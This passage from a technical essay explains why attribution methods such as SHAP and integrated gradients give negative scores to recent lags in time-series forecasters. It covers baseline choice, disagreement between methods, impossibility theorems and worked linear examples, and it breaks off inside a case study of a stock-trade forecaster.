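An attribution has the same sign as the weight when the input is above its baseline and the opposite sign when the input is below it. In the electricity chart, the score of −6 at lag 1 could come from a weight of −0.6 and demand in the last hour 10 megawatts above the baseline. It could also come from a weight of +0.6 and demand 10 megawatts below the baseline, in which case the forecaster is just predicting that low demand will continue. The analyst can't distinguish these cases from the bar alone and also needs the input value and the baseline.

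The table also holds for some nonlinear forecasters. Suppose raising the value at lag 1 never lowers the forecast, whatever the other lags are. Then the gradient at lag 1 is never negative. Integrated gradients and Shapley values computed from a baseline window can't be negative when the value at lag 1 is above its baseline, or positive when it is below. For these methods, the table can fail only if the direction of the effect changes somewhere between the baseline and the actual window.

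### One value, two baselines

If the last value is 12 and its weight is 0.9, its attribution is 0.9 × (12 − 15) = −2.7 against a baseline of 15 and 0.9 × (12 − 10) = +1.8 against a baseline of 10. Both scores are correct, because a last value of 12 gives a lower forecast than 15 would and a higher one than 10 would.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) demonstrates this shift on a small network trained on simulated data. One of its inputs has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the outcome rises by one unit for each unit of that input. If a network has learned this exactly, its gradient for that input is always 1. Its integrated gradients for the input are positive in about 98% of cases when the baseline is zero, but negative in half of cases when the baseline is the mean.

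Changing the baseline sample can also flip an attribution's sign. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the function x₁ − x₂² at x₂ = 4, where the slope in x₂ is −8. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of x₂² over the baseline sample, minus 16. If the sample is spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average is 13 and the Shapley value is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. Switching a forecaster's baseline sample from last month's windows to last year's could reverse a sign in the same way.

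Chen and Chen, in *Integrated Gradients in Finance*, a research poster, report such sign flips in a convolutional network and a transformer that predict a stock portfolio's monthly return from five market factors. Scores rose when the baseline was each factor's lowest observed value and fell when it was the highest. For the transformer, they favour the lowest value because each factor's score then kept the same sign across market regimes. Some of this stability follows from the arithmetic. Input minus the lowest observed value is never negative, so each score takes the sign of the average gradient. The sign is then closer to that of the factor's effect, but the effect is averaged along a path that starts from an extreme input. In the convolutional network, the lowest and highest values led to more sign flips than zero or the mean did.

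### One baseline, two methods

Two methods can also disagree about a sign when they share a baseline. Consider the function

f = x₁x₂² − 0.4x₁

at x₁ = x₂ = 1, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs. The output is 0.6 and the baseline output is 0. The slope in x₁ is x₂² − 0.4, which is +0.6 at the actual inputs and −0.4 at the baseline.

Integrated gradients average this slope along the straight line between the two points. At fraction α of the way, the slope is α² − 0.4, and its average is 1/3 − 0.4, so x₁ scores about −0.07. The Shapley value averages the effect of switching x₁ before x₂, which changes the output by −0.4, and after x₂, which changes it by +0.6, so x₁ scores +0.1. The score for x₂ is about 0.67 with integrated gradients and 0.5 with Shapley values, so both methods' scores add up to 0.6. An analyst would report that x₁ lowered the output slightly if they used integrated gradients,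 but that it raised the output if they used Shapley values.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain geometrically how integrated gradients and Shapley values differ. The combinations of values between the baseline and the actual inputs form a box. Integrated gradients follow its diagonal, while Shapley values average over routes along its edges. In this example, the slope in x₁ is negative wherever x₂ is below about 0.63, which is true on 63% of the diagonal but on only one of the two edges along which x₁ changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually makes little sense, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. They want researchers to report choices such as the baseline along with the scores.

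Conditional Shapley values, which fill in absent inputs with values that tend to occur with the present ones, can reverse signs even in a linear model. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f = 100x + y, where the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. At (1, 1), the conditional Shapley value of y is about −7.9, although y has a weight of +1 and is above its mean of 2/3. At (1, 0), it is about +16.1. The signs reverse because x is always 1 when y is 0 but only half the time when y is 1, so part of x's effect is attributed to y. The marginal approach ignores this correlation and gives +0.33 and −0.67, as expected from y's weight.

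### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Nineteen counted opposite signs for a top feature as a disagreement between methods, while 24 thought the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable. Krishna and colleagues defined sign agreement as the share of the top k features that appear in both methods' lists with the same sign. Sign agreement can therefore be low because the lists contain different features, even if no feature has opposite signs.

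They compared six methods on several kinds of model. The closest to a forecaster was an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank and sign to fewer than 10% of its 11 top-scoring words. Agreement was much higher on images between KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. The two methods had 95% of their top image segments in common, and 92% of their top segments matched in sign as well.

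On tabular data, plain gradients agreed well with a smoothed version of themselves, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but plain gradients and integrated gradients disagreed strongly. This pattern fits Koenen and Wright's view that much of the disagreement in this literature arises because methods measure different quantities. A gradient measures an effect and integrated gradients measure a contribution, so their signs should differ whenever a linear model's input is below its baseline. Many practitioners don't seem to resolve disagreements by considering what each method measures. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no idea how to choose.

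Agreement between methods doesn't prove that a sign is right either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for features inside a language model with the causal effects of intervening directly on those features. Agreement among the methods did not predict their agreement with the causal effects.

### Averages over many forecasts

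Analysts often average a lag's scores over many forecasts to describe the forecaster in general. In a linear forecaster, this gives

mean attribution = weight × (mean input − baseline)

If the baseline is the mean input, the signed scores at a lag average zero whatever its weight. For example, with a weight of 0.9 and three inputs whose last values are 8, 10 and 12, the scores against a baseline of 10 are −1.8, 0 and +1.8. Their average is −4.5 against a baseline of 15 and +4.5 against a baseline of 5. A chart of mean signed scores can therefore show zero at the lag that matters most, or a negative bar at a lag with a positive weight.

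Completeness also constrains the average attribution scores of nonlinear forecasters. It requires the scores for each window to sum to the difference between that window's forecast and the mean forecast over the baseline sample. If the analyst explains the same windows that make up the baseline sample, these differences average zero, so the mean scores of all the lags must sum to zero. If the average is negative at recent lags, it must therefore be positive at some other lag.

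*Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) averages the absolute values of the scores for a model that uses 30 past observations. This prevents the cancellation but discards the direction. An analyst can keep the direction by plotting each score against its input value. For a linear forecaster, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the weight, and changing the baseline only moves the line up or down. A curve or a wide scatter suggests that a single sign can't summarise the effect.

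Counting signs is also misleading. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, computed Shapley values for 100 loan applications and found that the value for income had its more common sign in only 53% of them. They treat this as instability, though they allow that some of it reflects real interactions between income and loan size. But a constant effect would also produce a roughly even split if about half of the applicants had incomes above the baseline.

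Averaging attribution scores may permanently remove some of the information about direction that individual scores contain. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found in language-model experiments that attributions for single cases had an advantage in matching the direction of causal effects, and that averaging eliminated this advantage.

### Negative scores for accuracy

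In error-based scores, a negative sign means that the input made the forecast worse, so the sign doesn't show the direction of the contribution or the effect.

The sign also depends on what happened next. For the two-lag forecaster with inputs of 12 and 10, the error-based Shapley values were −16.8 for lag 1 and +3.36 for lag 2 when the next value was 9. If the next value is 14 instead, they become +43.2 and −8.64. In both cases the forecast is 12.8 and lag 1 raised it, which increased the error when the outcome was 9 but reduced it when the outcome was 14. A score defined as the increase in error would reverse all of these signs, so readers need to know the exact definition to interpret a chart of the values.

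### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad range of attribution methods and models, no general way of working out a feature's effect from its contribution beats guessing.

The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. Here, linear means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorems don't cover them.

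The theorems also require that the input in question can vary continuously around its actual value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour near the actual input, it contains models that behave that way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

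A forecaster with one lag illustrates the proof. Suppose the last value is 12 and the baseline is 8. The forecast falls by 5 as the last value goes from 8 to 11, then rises by 1 for each further unit. Between 8 and 12 it changes by −5 + 1 = −4, so completeness requires a score of −4, even though raising the last value from 12 raises the forecast. Another forecaster could give the same forecasts from 11 upwards, but with a rise of 3 between 8 and 11, and its score would be +4. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the class contains a model for every combination of behaviour near the actual input and possible score. Linearity extends the argument to longer windows, because lag 1 must get the same score in a forecaster that ignores all the other lags.

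"No better than guessing" refers here to the sum of two probabilities, specificity and sensitivity. Suppose a user must decide from the scores whether the forecast rises or falls as the last value increases. Specificity is the probability that the user answers "rises" when the forecast rises, and sensitivity is the probability that the user answers "falls" when it falls. Each is taken for the model in the class where it is lowest. A coin toss has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, while always answering "falls" gives 0 and 1. Guessing always gives a sum of 1, and by the theorem no rule based on the scores can give a higher one.

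This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that half of the signs in a typical forecaster's chart are misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for the much simpler models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, if the mean of xⁿ over the baseline sample is between 0.5 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of the models. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline values are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the slope is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.25a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

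Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of which involved forecasting. They checked whether attribution scores could be used to predict if raising a feature would give a higher output than lowering it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

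Part of this failure may have a simpler explanation than the theorems. The test compared the raw score with a threshold without dividing it by the input's distance from its baseline. Even a linear model's scores would do badly on such a test with the mean as the baseline, because many inputs lie below the mean. Integrated gradients generally did worse with the mean than with the minimum, which fits this explanation.

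### Simpler models and direct queries

The theorems don't apply if the analyst knows the forecaster belongs to a simple enough class, such as linear forecasters, whose weights follow directly from the scores.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how simple a model must be for other explanations to be informative. It defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the output, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. SHAP values are informative for decision trees with a fixed maximum depth, given enough data points, but not for trees of unlimited depth. Gradients are informative for functions whose slopes are bounded and change slowly, but not for differentiable functions in general. For example, a nearly linear function can have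 tiny, steep ripples, so its gradient at any point may reflect only a ripple.

This is of limited help to someone reading a forecaster's chart, because an explanation can be informative in this sense without settling the sign of an effect. Someone would also have to show that the trained network is simple enough. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorems still apply to SHAP and integrated gradients when there is a limit on how steeply the model can change. Günther and colleagues suggest adding to the explanation instead, for example by reporting a gradient with a guarantee that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of the window.

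The analyst can also query the model directly instead of using the scores. One extra run shows the effect of a single change, but a claim about a range of changes requires more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for detecting whether any change within a given range moves the output by at least a given amount. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the question is whether a change of up to 5% in one input can move the output by at least 1%. Five runs at random points then detect such an effect about 92% of the time, without false alarms.

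The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary independently. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Narrowing the question can reduce that number. For example, testing what happens when the last three hours of demand all rise by the same amount means varying only one number.

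## Why the latest steps can receive negative attributions

In the electricity chart, the bars for the three latest hours are negative, and the bar at lag 1 is −6 megawatts. At least five causes can produce that bar. In four of them, a higher value at lag 1 would have raised the forecast of the next hour's demand. The examples below use linear forecasters, where each attribution is the weight times the input minus its baseline, or weight × (input − baseline). The baseline is 100 megawatts for every hour unless stated otherwise.

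### Low demand that the forecaster expects to last

Suppose the forecaster is

forecast = 10 + 0.6y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1y₃

and demand over the last three hours was 94, 92 and then 90 megawatts. The scores are 0.6 × (90 − 100) = −6 at lag 1, −1.6 at lag 2 and −0.6 at lag 3. All three weights are positive. The bars are negative only because demand is below the baseline, and the forecast of 91.8 means that the forecaster expects it to stay low.

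The choice of baseline is the simplest explanation of the chart, and it requires nothing unusual in the model or the data. If the baseline is the average over all hours, the latest hours will get negative scores on most nights. A baseline of past windows that end at the same hour of the day would remove the daily cycle from the comparison.

### A forecaster that expects the last change to reverse

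Some series tend to undo part of each change. If 30% of a change usually disappears at the next step, a good forecast is

next change = −0.3 × last change

Against a baseline of no change, the last change has an attribution of −6 after a rise of 20 megawatts and +6 after a fall of 20 megawatts.

The same forecaster looks different when written in terms of levels, meaning the demand values themselves:

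forecast = y₁ − 0.3(y₁ − y₂) = 0.7y₁ + 0.3y₂

Both weights are now positive, and raising the last value by 10 raises the forecast by 7. The last value gets a negative weight only if the forecaster predicts a reversal larger than the last change. For example, a weight of −1.3 on the last change gives a forecast of −0.3y₁ + 1.3y₂. This could suit an alternating series, such as the weekly orders of a shop that buys two weeks' stock at a time.

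An analyst therefore has to know whether the inputs are levels or changes. In Naviglio and Lillo's study, for example, the past stock returns that got negative scores are changes in price.

### Data differenced before training

Analysts often difference a series before training, replacing each value with its change from the previous value. This removes trends, but it can create negative weights even when the original series has no tendency to reverse after a rise or fall.

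Suppose demand is a fixed level plus independent noise, and the forecaster receives only the last three changes, d₁ (the latest), d₂ and d₃. These changes connect four values, y₁ to y₄. The best estimate of the fixed level is the average of the four, which is also the best forecast of the next value. The best forecast of the next change is therefore

(y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄)/4 − y₁

Each earlier value equals y₁ minus the changes since then, so y₂ = y₁ − d₁, y₃ = y₁ − d₁ − d₂ and y₄ = y₁ − d₁ − d₂ − d₃. Substituting these gives

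next change = −¾d₁ − ½d₂ − ¼d₃

With n changes, the weights run from −n/(n + 1) on the latest change to −1/(n + 1) on the oldest. A 24-hour window has 23 changes, so the latest gets a weight of about −0.96.

If demand was 98, 99, 101 and then 109, the changes were 1, 2 and 8. The latest change scores −6, the one before it −1 and the oldest −0.25. These scores have the same shape as the electricity chart, with three negative bars, the longest at lag 1. But the forecaster is only averaging the four values to get 101.75. If the inputs are levels instead, each has a weight of +¼, and lag 1 scores +2.25 against a baseline of 100. The latest step therefore scores −6 or +2.25 for the same forecast, depending on whether the analyst writes the inputs as changes or levels.

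The caption "The series corrects itself" would also be wrong as a causal claim. High values tend to precede lower ones in this series because the next hour's noise is independent of this hour's. Raising demand now would not affect demand an hour later.

The result also holds for weighted averages of past levels. If the weights are positive and sum to 1, the weight on each change is minus the total weight on the levels before that change. For example, exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method, might give the levels weights of 0.4, 0.24, 0.144 and so on. Written in terms of changes, its weights are −0.6, −0.36, −0.216 and so on. We should therefore expect a forecaster that averages recent levels to have negative weights on recent changes.

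Correlations between changes in the series can help distinguish averaging from reversal. For noise around a fixed level, successive changes have a correlation of −0.5, and changes further apart are uncorrelated. If each change tends to undo 30% of the last one, the correlation is −0.3 between successive changes and +0.09 between changes two steps apart.

### A forecaster that extends a slope

A forecaster can also draw a straight line through the last two values and extend it by one step:

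forecast = y₁ + (y₁ − y₂) = 2y₁ − y₂

Lag 2 has a weight of −1 because a higher value there lowers the recent slope. If demand falls from 101 to 97 and the baseline is 100, lag 1 gets an attribution of 2 × (−3) = −6 and lag 2 gets −1 × 1 = −1. Lag 1's attribution is negative because its weight is positive and its value is below the baseline, while lag 2's is negative because its weight is negative and its value is above the baseline.

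Extending the line by h steps gives (1 + h)y₁ − h × y₂, so the weight on lag 2 becomes more negative as the horizon grows. For a forecast three hours ahead, the same two values receive scores of −12 and −3. Plotting the scores across the horizon, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, makes this growth easy to see.

Fitting the line to more points moves the negative weights away from the latest steps. For four points, the least-squares slope is (1.5y₁ + 0.5y₂ − 0.5y₃ − 1.5y₄)/5. The next step lies 2.5 steps after the middle of the window, so the forecast is the average of the four values plus 2.5 times the slope:

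forecast = y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0 × y₃ − 0.5y₄

Here only the oldest value has a negative weight. When a line is fitted to 24 hours, the oldest eight hours have negative weights. Extending the slope can therefore explain negative weights on recent steps only if the line is fitted to very few steps.

### A network that subtracts the last value

Some networks subtract the last value from the whole window, make a forecast from the result, and add the last value back. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, introduced a linear forecaster of this kind called NLinear. With three lags, and leaving out the constant, it is

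forecast = y₁ + a₂(y₂ − y₁) + a₃(y₃ − y₁) = (1 − a₂ − a₃)y₁ + a₂y₂ + a₃y₃

The weight on the last value is 1 minus the sum of the other weights. If a₂ = 0.8 and a₃ = 0.5, the last value's weight is 1 − 1.3 = −0.3. With demand at 120 in all three hours, the last value's score is −6, while the two earlier values' scores are +16 and +10.

Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, prove that NLinear can represent exactly those linear forecasters whose weights sum to 1. The last weight is therefore negative only if training makes the other weights sum to more than 1, which subtracting the last value doesn't guarantee. The weights of the alternating forecaster −0.3y₁ + 1.3y₂ also sum to 1, so NLinear could represent it. Tests on inputs and outputs can't distinguish a network that subtracts the last value from a plain linear layer that has learned the same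 weights, but the analyst can check the code.

The layer's weights can be misleading. After the subtraction, the input at lag 1 is always zero, so the layer's weight for it has no effect on the forecast. Training to reduce the forecasting error therefore does not adjust that weight, and an analyst who plots the layer's weights would see an arbitrary number at lag 1.

Zeng and colleagues added the subtraction to handle series whose level differs between the training and test periods. On a dataset of hourly readings from electricity transformers, where such a shift is visible, NLinear's squared error 720 steps ahead was 0.394, compared with 0.698 for a plain linear layer. On electricity consumption data without an obvious shift, NLinear's error was slightly higher than the linear layer's, at 0.210 compared with 0.203.

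### Normalising each window

Reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, is a related technique that many neural forecasters use. It subtracts the window's mean μ, divides by the window's standard deviation σ, and reverses both steps after the network f has made its forecast:

forecast = μ + σ × f((y − μ)/σ)

Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, tested RevIN on the transformer PatchTST, evaluating it on users and dates that were not in the training data. For 24-hour forecasts of electricity use from a week of data, the squared error was 0.93 with RevIN and 23.55 with one fixed mean and scale for all the data. RevIN did worse on road traffic, where its error was 7.30, compared with 6.51 for the fixed mean and scale. They point out that removing each window's level and scale can discard information useful for the forecast.

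If f is a linear layer with weights aᵢ, the weight on the raw value at lag i follows from Toner and Darlow's algebra:

wᵢ = aᵢ + (1 − sum of all a)/L

These weights also sum to 1, but RevIN spreads the correction evenly over all L lags, whereas NLinear applies it all to the latest one. With 24 lags and layer weights that sum to 1.6, each raw weight is 0.025 below its layer weight, so a layer weight of +0.01 at lag 1 would become a raw weight of −0.015. The correction can flip the sign of a small weight, but it doesn't affect the latest steps more than the others. The forecaster is also not quite linear, because the layer's constant is multiplied by σ, which depends on every input.

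RevIN also simplifies integrated gradients. If the baseline is a flat line, every later window on the path to the actual window has the same shape after normalisation, so f receives the same input all along the path. The gradient is therefore constant, and the score is exactly

gradient × (input − baseline)

however nonlinear f is, apart from a tiny constant that software adds to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing the score by the input's distance from the baseline then gives the input's local effect on the forecast, which is not generally true for neural networks.

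Attributions computed on normalised values measure something different from those computed on raw values. The usual baseline of zero then corresponds to the mean of the input's own window, and the scores leave out the input's effect on μ and σ. The contributions in PatchDecomp (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026), a forecaster designed to be interpretable, also leave out this effect. PatchDecomp normalises each window with RevIN, divides it into segments called patches, and splits the network's output exactly into one contribution per patch. It then restores the mean and scale. A patch of unusually high demand raises the final forecast through the restored mean, but its contribution does not include this effect.

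Some software also changes the sign convention. In integrated gradients, a negative input flips the sign of the score. *Right on Time* (2024), which presents a method for correcting time-series models through their explanations, treats this as undesirable and multiplies the averaged gradient by the input's absolute value instead of the input itself. In the low-demand example, with the mean subtracted from the inputs, this changes the score at lag 1 from −6 to +6. The new sign matches the sign of the effect, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

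### Why large scores gather at recent lags

One reason to expect the largest scores at recent lags is that many series have a short memory. For the series whose deviations shrink to 0.8 of their size at each step, for example, the best forecast depends only on lag 1 if the noise at each step is independent.

Exchange rates seem close to this. Zeng and colleagues found that repeating the last value of the exchange-rate data beat all the transformers they tested, by around 45%. They also plotted the weights of DLinear, which splits the window into a moving average and a remainder and applies a linear layer to each. On exchange rates, the moving-average layer gave larger weights to steps closer to the forecast. But these weights apply to smoothed values, so the weight of a single raw lag depends on both layers.

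The pattern can also depend on the forecast horizon. On hourly traffic data, DLinear's weights on the latest hour were high for forecasts about a whole number of days ahead, and higher still at whole weeks. The latest hour was useful at those horizons because it fell at the same time of day as the hour being forecast.

In recurrent networks, large scores can appear mostly at recent lags even if the network uses older values. In an LSTM, the gradient for an early input is a product with one factor for each later step. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) shows that each factor is roughly a product of terms between 0 and 1, including the forget gate, which controls how much of the old state the network keeps. If each factor is 0.9, the gradient 30 steps back is about 4% of the gradient at the latest step.

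The test used artificial series of 100 steps. The correct class depended on whether a block of ones was added to or subtracted from random noise. When the block was in the first 30 steps, the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time. It had barely learned the task, so its small gradients at the early steps may have accurately reflected how little it used them. A block between steps 30 and 70 gave clearer evidence. The LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, so it must have used those steps, but the overlap between its gradients and the block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure was strict, since even a block in the last 30 steps scored only 0.019.

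This experiment used the absolute values of plain gradients in a classifier. It could explain why large attributions cluster at recent lags, but not why they are negative. Shapley values don't use gradients, so an analyst who suspects that gradients are fading can compute Shapley values for blocks of older steps, or replace those steps with baseline values and measure how much the forecast changes.

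### Checks that separate the causes

The table shows the results of five checks on the examples above. The second column gives the attribution after the analyst lowers a flat baseline from 100 to 80. The third and fourth columns show how much the forecast of the next value moves, including for forecasters that work with changes.

| Cause | Lower the baseline from 100 to 80 | Raise the last value by 1 | Raise the whole window by 10 | Compare rising and falling windows | Score another form of the inputs |
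|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand expected to last: 10 + 0.6y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1y₃ | Lag 1 goes from −6 to +6 | +0.6 | +9 | Lag 1 is negative whenever the last value is below the baseline | With a zero baseline, lag 1 scores +54 on raw values and −6 after subtracting a training mean of 100 |
| Reversal: −0.3 × last change | Stays at −6, since any flat baseline means no change | +0.7 | +10 | Negative after a rise, positive after a fall | Weights on levels are 0.7 and 0.3 |
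| Differenced noise: −¾d₁ − ½d₂ − ¼d₃ | Stays at −6 | +0.25 | +10 | Negative after a rise, positive after a fall | Weights on levels are all 0.25 |
| Slope: 2y₁ − y₂ | Lag 1 goes from −6 to +34, lag 2 from −1 to −21 | +2 | +10 | Both lags are negative when demand falls through the baseline and positive when it rises through it | Weight on the last change is +1 |
| Last value subtracted: −0.3y₁ + 0.8y₂ + 0.5y₃ | Lag 1 goes from −6 to −12 | −0.3 | +10 | Lag 1 is negative whenever the last value is above the baseline | After the subtraction, lag 1 always scores zero |

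The most useful first check is to raise the last value. If the forecast of the next value falls, that rules out the first four examples. If it rises by less than the input did, that suggests persistence or averaging, and if it rises by more, that suggests slope extension. When the inputs are changes between consecutive values, the analyst has to alter the original series and difference it again, because raising any value in that series except the last increases one change and reduces the next.

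Changing the baseline gives the same information for a linear forecaster. When the baseline falls by 20, the score at each lag changes by 20 times that lag's weight. In the first row, the score rises by 12, so the weight is 0.6. In the last row, the score falls by 6, so the weight is −0.3.

Adding 10 to every value in the window tests whether the forecaster pulls its forecasts towards a fixed level. The first example returns partly towards 100, so its forecast rises by only 9. In the other examples, the weights on levels sum to 1, so the forecast rises by the full 10. RevIN guarantees the full rise for any network inside it, because adding a constant to the window changes μ but not the normalised window. NLinear's subtraction guarantees it too. If a network without such a step also shows the full rise, it has learned to do so from the data.

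Toner and Darlow describe a way to recover all the weights of a linear forecaster without RevIN exactly. The analyst first inputs a window of zeros, which returns the constant. The analyst then inputs one window for each lag, with a 1 at that lag and zeros elsewhere, and subtracts the constant from each output to get that lag's weight. For a nonlinear network, making changes of several sizes to real windows is better.

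Temporal Integrated Gradients, a method in the software library *Time Interpret* (2023), comes close to this test. It keeps all the earlier steps fixed and moves only the last one from its baseline to its actual value. For a series with one variable, the score must equal the forecast at the actual value minus the forecast at the baseline. The sign therefore still depends on the baseline, but if the baseline is 1 below the actual value, the score is the effect of that increase of 1 on the forecast.

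A forecaster can combine several of these causes. A network might predict little change at night but extrapolate the recent slope during the morning rise, so the analyst should run the checks separately for different kinds of window. When neighbouring hours are almost equal, a pair of weights such as −0.3 and 1.3 can also arise by chance during training. Agreement with one row of the table is evidence about the response function, not the internal computation.

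### How published studies have read the pattern

In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, for example, Kim and Park (2026) trained a recurrent network to forecast the next day's return on the S&P 500 share index from 20 days of data on 11 variables. They computed Shapley values for groups of variables over stretches of days, using the variables' means as the baseline. Before a day on which the index fell by 3.63%, the largest score was −0.009, for the 10-day and 20-day moving averages of the price over the latest seven days. Kim and Park interpret such scores as "negative predictive cues" before the decline.

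Their second case makes this interpretation doubtful. Before a quiet day, when the index moved by less than 0.2%, the moving averages over the latest ten days again had the largest score, at −0.008. The score was almost the same before the crash, so it is weak evidence of a warning sign.

The network may respond to the gap between the current price and its moving average, much as the slope forecaster responds to the gap between y₁ and y₂. Prices would then have a positive weight and moving averages a negative one. In the quiet case, the latest opening, low and closing prices did score positively, at +0.006. The index in 2022 was far above its average since 2005, so both groups would be far above their baselines and get large scores of opposite sign. Kim and Park list the scores without the input values or baselines, so their results don't show whether this happened. Raising the prices and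 the moving averages together would test this explanation.

*Spatio-Temporal Momentum* (2023) trains a simple network to produce trading signals for US shares. It reads signs in a better way, by plotting each Shapley value against the value of its input. If higher inputs go with a lower signal, it describes this as mean reversion, and if they go with a higher signal, as momentum. The plot shows the direction of the effect, but that is not enough to support the label "mean reversion". The top input for Bank of America's signal was a measure of another company's price trend from four days earlier, and a negative response to that input is not evidence that Bank of America's own price returns to a mean.

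*Explainable cluster-based learning for prediction of postprandial glycemic events* reports that recent glucose readings had both strongly positive and strongly negative Shapley values when models predicted high or low blood sugar after meals. The paper attributes this variation to context, which may matter, but a constant positive weight would also produce both signs, as with the loan applicants' incomes.

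*CNN-transformer-based model explained by SHAP and multi-head attention weights* interprets negative scores most cautiously, saying only that they mark input steps that pushed the forecast downward.

None of these studies tests the alternative causes against one another, and no published study appears to show that negative scores at the latest steps identify any one mechanism. They are unlikely to do so, because in the examples above a score of −6 at lag 1 is compatible with weights of 0.6, 0.7, 0.25, 2 and −0.3 on the last level.

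## A worked case: past returns in a stock-price forecaster

Naviglio and Lillo's network gave negative scores to Apple's positive past returns, and they went further than the studies above in checking what such scores mean. They sorted the network's forecasts by the last trade's effect on the price, expressed the pattern as a short formula, and tested the formula on data they had not used to fit it.

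### Ten stocks, one trade ahead

The data cover ten NASDAQ stocks in June 2024, with time measured in trades instead of minutes. Each trade has a signed volume and a return. The signed volume is the number of shares, positive if the buyer initiated the trade and negative if the seller did. The return is the logarithmic change in price from just before that trade to just before the next one. Naviglio and Lillo dropped the first and last half hour of each day and the most extreme observations. They trained on the first half of the sample and tested on the second.

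Five of the stocks (Bank of America, Intel, Cisco, Comcast and Pfizer) are "large-tick", meaning that the gap between the best buying and selling prices is nearly always one tick, the smallest price step the exchange allows. Their average gaps are 1.16 to 1.20 ticks. The "small-tick" stocks are Amazon, Apple, Gilead, Tesla and Nvidia, with average gaps of 1.70 to 6.27 ticks.

The network receives the last 20 returns and the last 20 signed volumes and forecasts the next value of each. It has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, with about 8,900 adjustable parameters in total. Each hidden unit applies tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and +1. The benchmark is a vector autoregression, which forecasts both values as weighted sums of the same 40 inputs.

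Naviglio and Lillo measured accuracy by R², the share of the variance in outcomes that the forecasts explain. For returns, the network was more accurate than the linear model on every stock except Gilead, with an average R² of 0.071 against 0.050. For signed volumes, it was more accurate on all five small-tick stocks but on only two of the large-tick ones. As they added lags, the linear model stopped improving after the first few, while the network's test score rose and fell irregularly. Small differences between the network and another model may therefore be noise.

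### Scores that look like reversal

The attributions are DeepSHAP scores, measured against a sample of windows. The network forecasts the next return and the next signed volume, and the largest scores are at lag 1 for both forecasts and in both groups of stocks. In both forecasts, past buying gets positive scores and past selling gets negative ones. In the return forecast, past returns tend to get scores opposite in sign to the returns themselves, which Naviglio and Lillo first read as short-term reversal.

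The baseline probably doesn't explain this pattern. The average return from one trade to the next is close to zero, so positive returns lie above the baseline and negative returns below it. In a linear forecaster, the pattern would mean that the last return has a negative weight. That weight could come from averaging recent prices or from a tendency for prices to reverse.

Naviglio and Lillo's reading of another chart, which shows the scores for past returns in the volume forecast, is doubtful. They link large price moves to more trading activity, but the network forecasts signed volume, so a positive score means more buying or less selling, not necessarily more trading.

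### Sorting forecasts by the last trade

To check the reversal interpretation, Naviglio and Lillo grouped the windows by the size and sign of the last return and by whether the window ended in a buy or a sell, then averaged the network's forecasts in each group. They left the other inputs at their observed values.

The forecast return is positive after a buy for most values of the last return, and negative after a sell. If the last return set the direction, the forecast would fall as the last return rose, whatever the last trade was. The forecast is furthest from zero when the last return is about zero, and it shrinks as the last return grows in either direction. The last trade therefore mostly sets the forecast's direction, while the last return affects its size. Naviglio and Lillo call the last return a "state variable" for this reason. They suggest that when a buy has not yet moved the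 price, the buying pressure may still affect it later, whereas after a price move much of that pressure may be gone.

A made-up forecaster shows how this pattern can look like reversal in a SHAP chart. After a buy, it forecasts +3 if the price did not move and +1 if it moved in either direction. After a sell, it forecasts −3 if the price did not move and −1 if it did. In the baseline sample, buys and sells are equally common, and half of each move the price.

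| Last trade | Last return | Forecast | Score of last trade | Score of last return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | zero | +3 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
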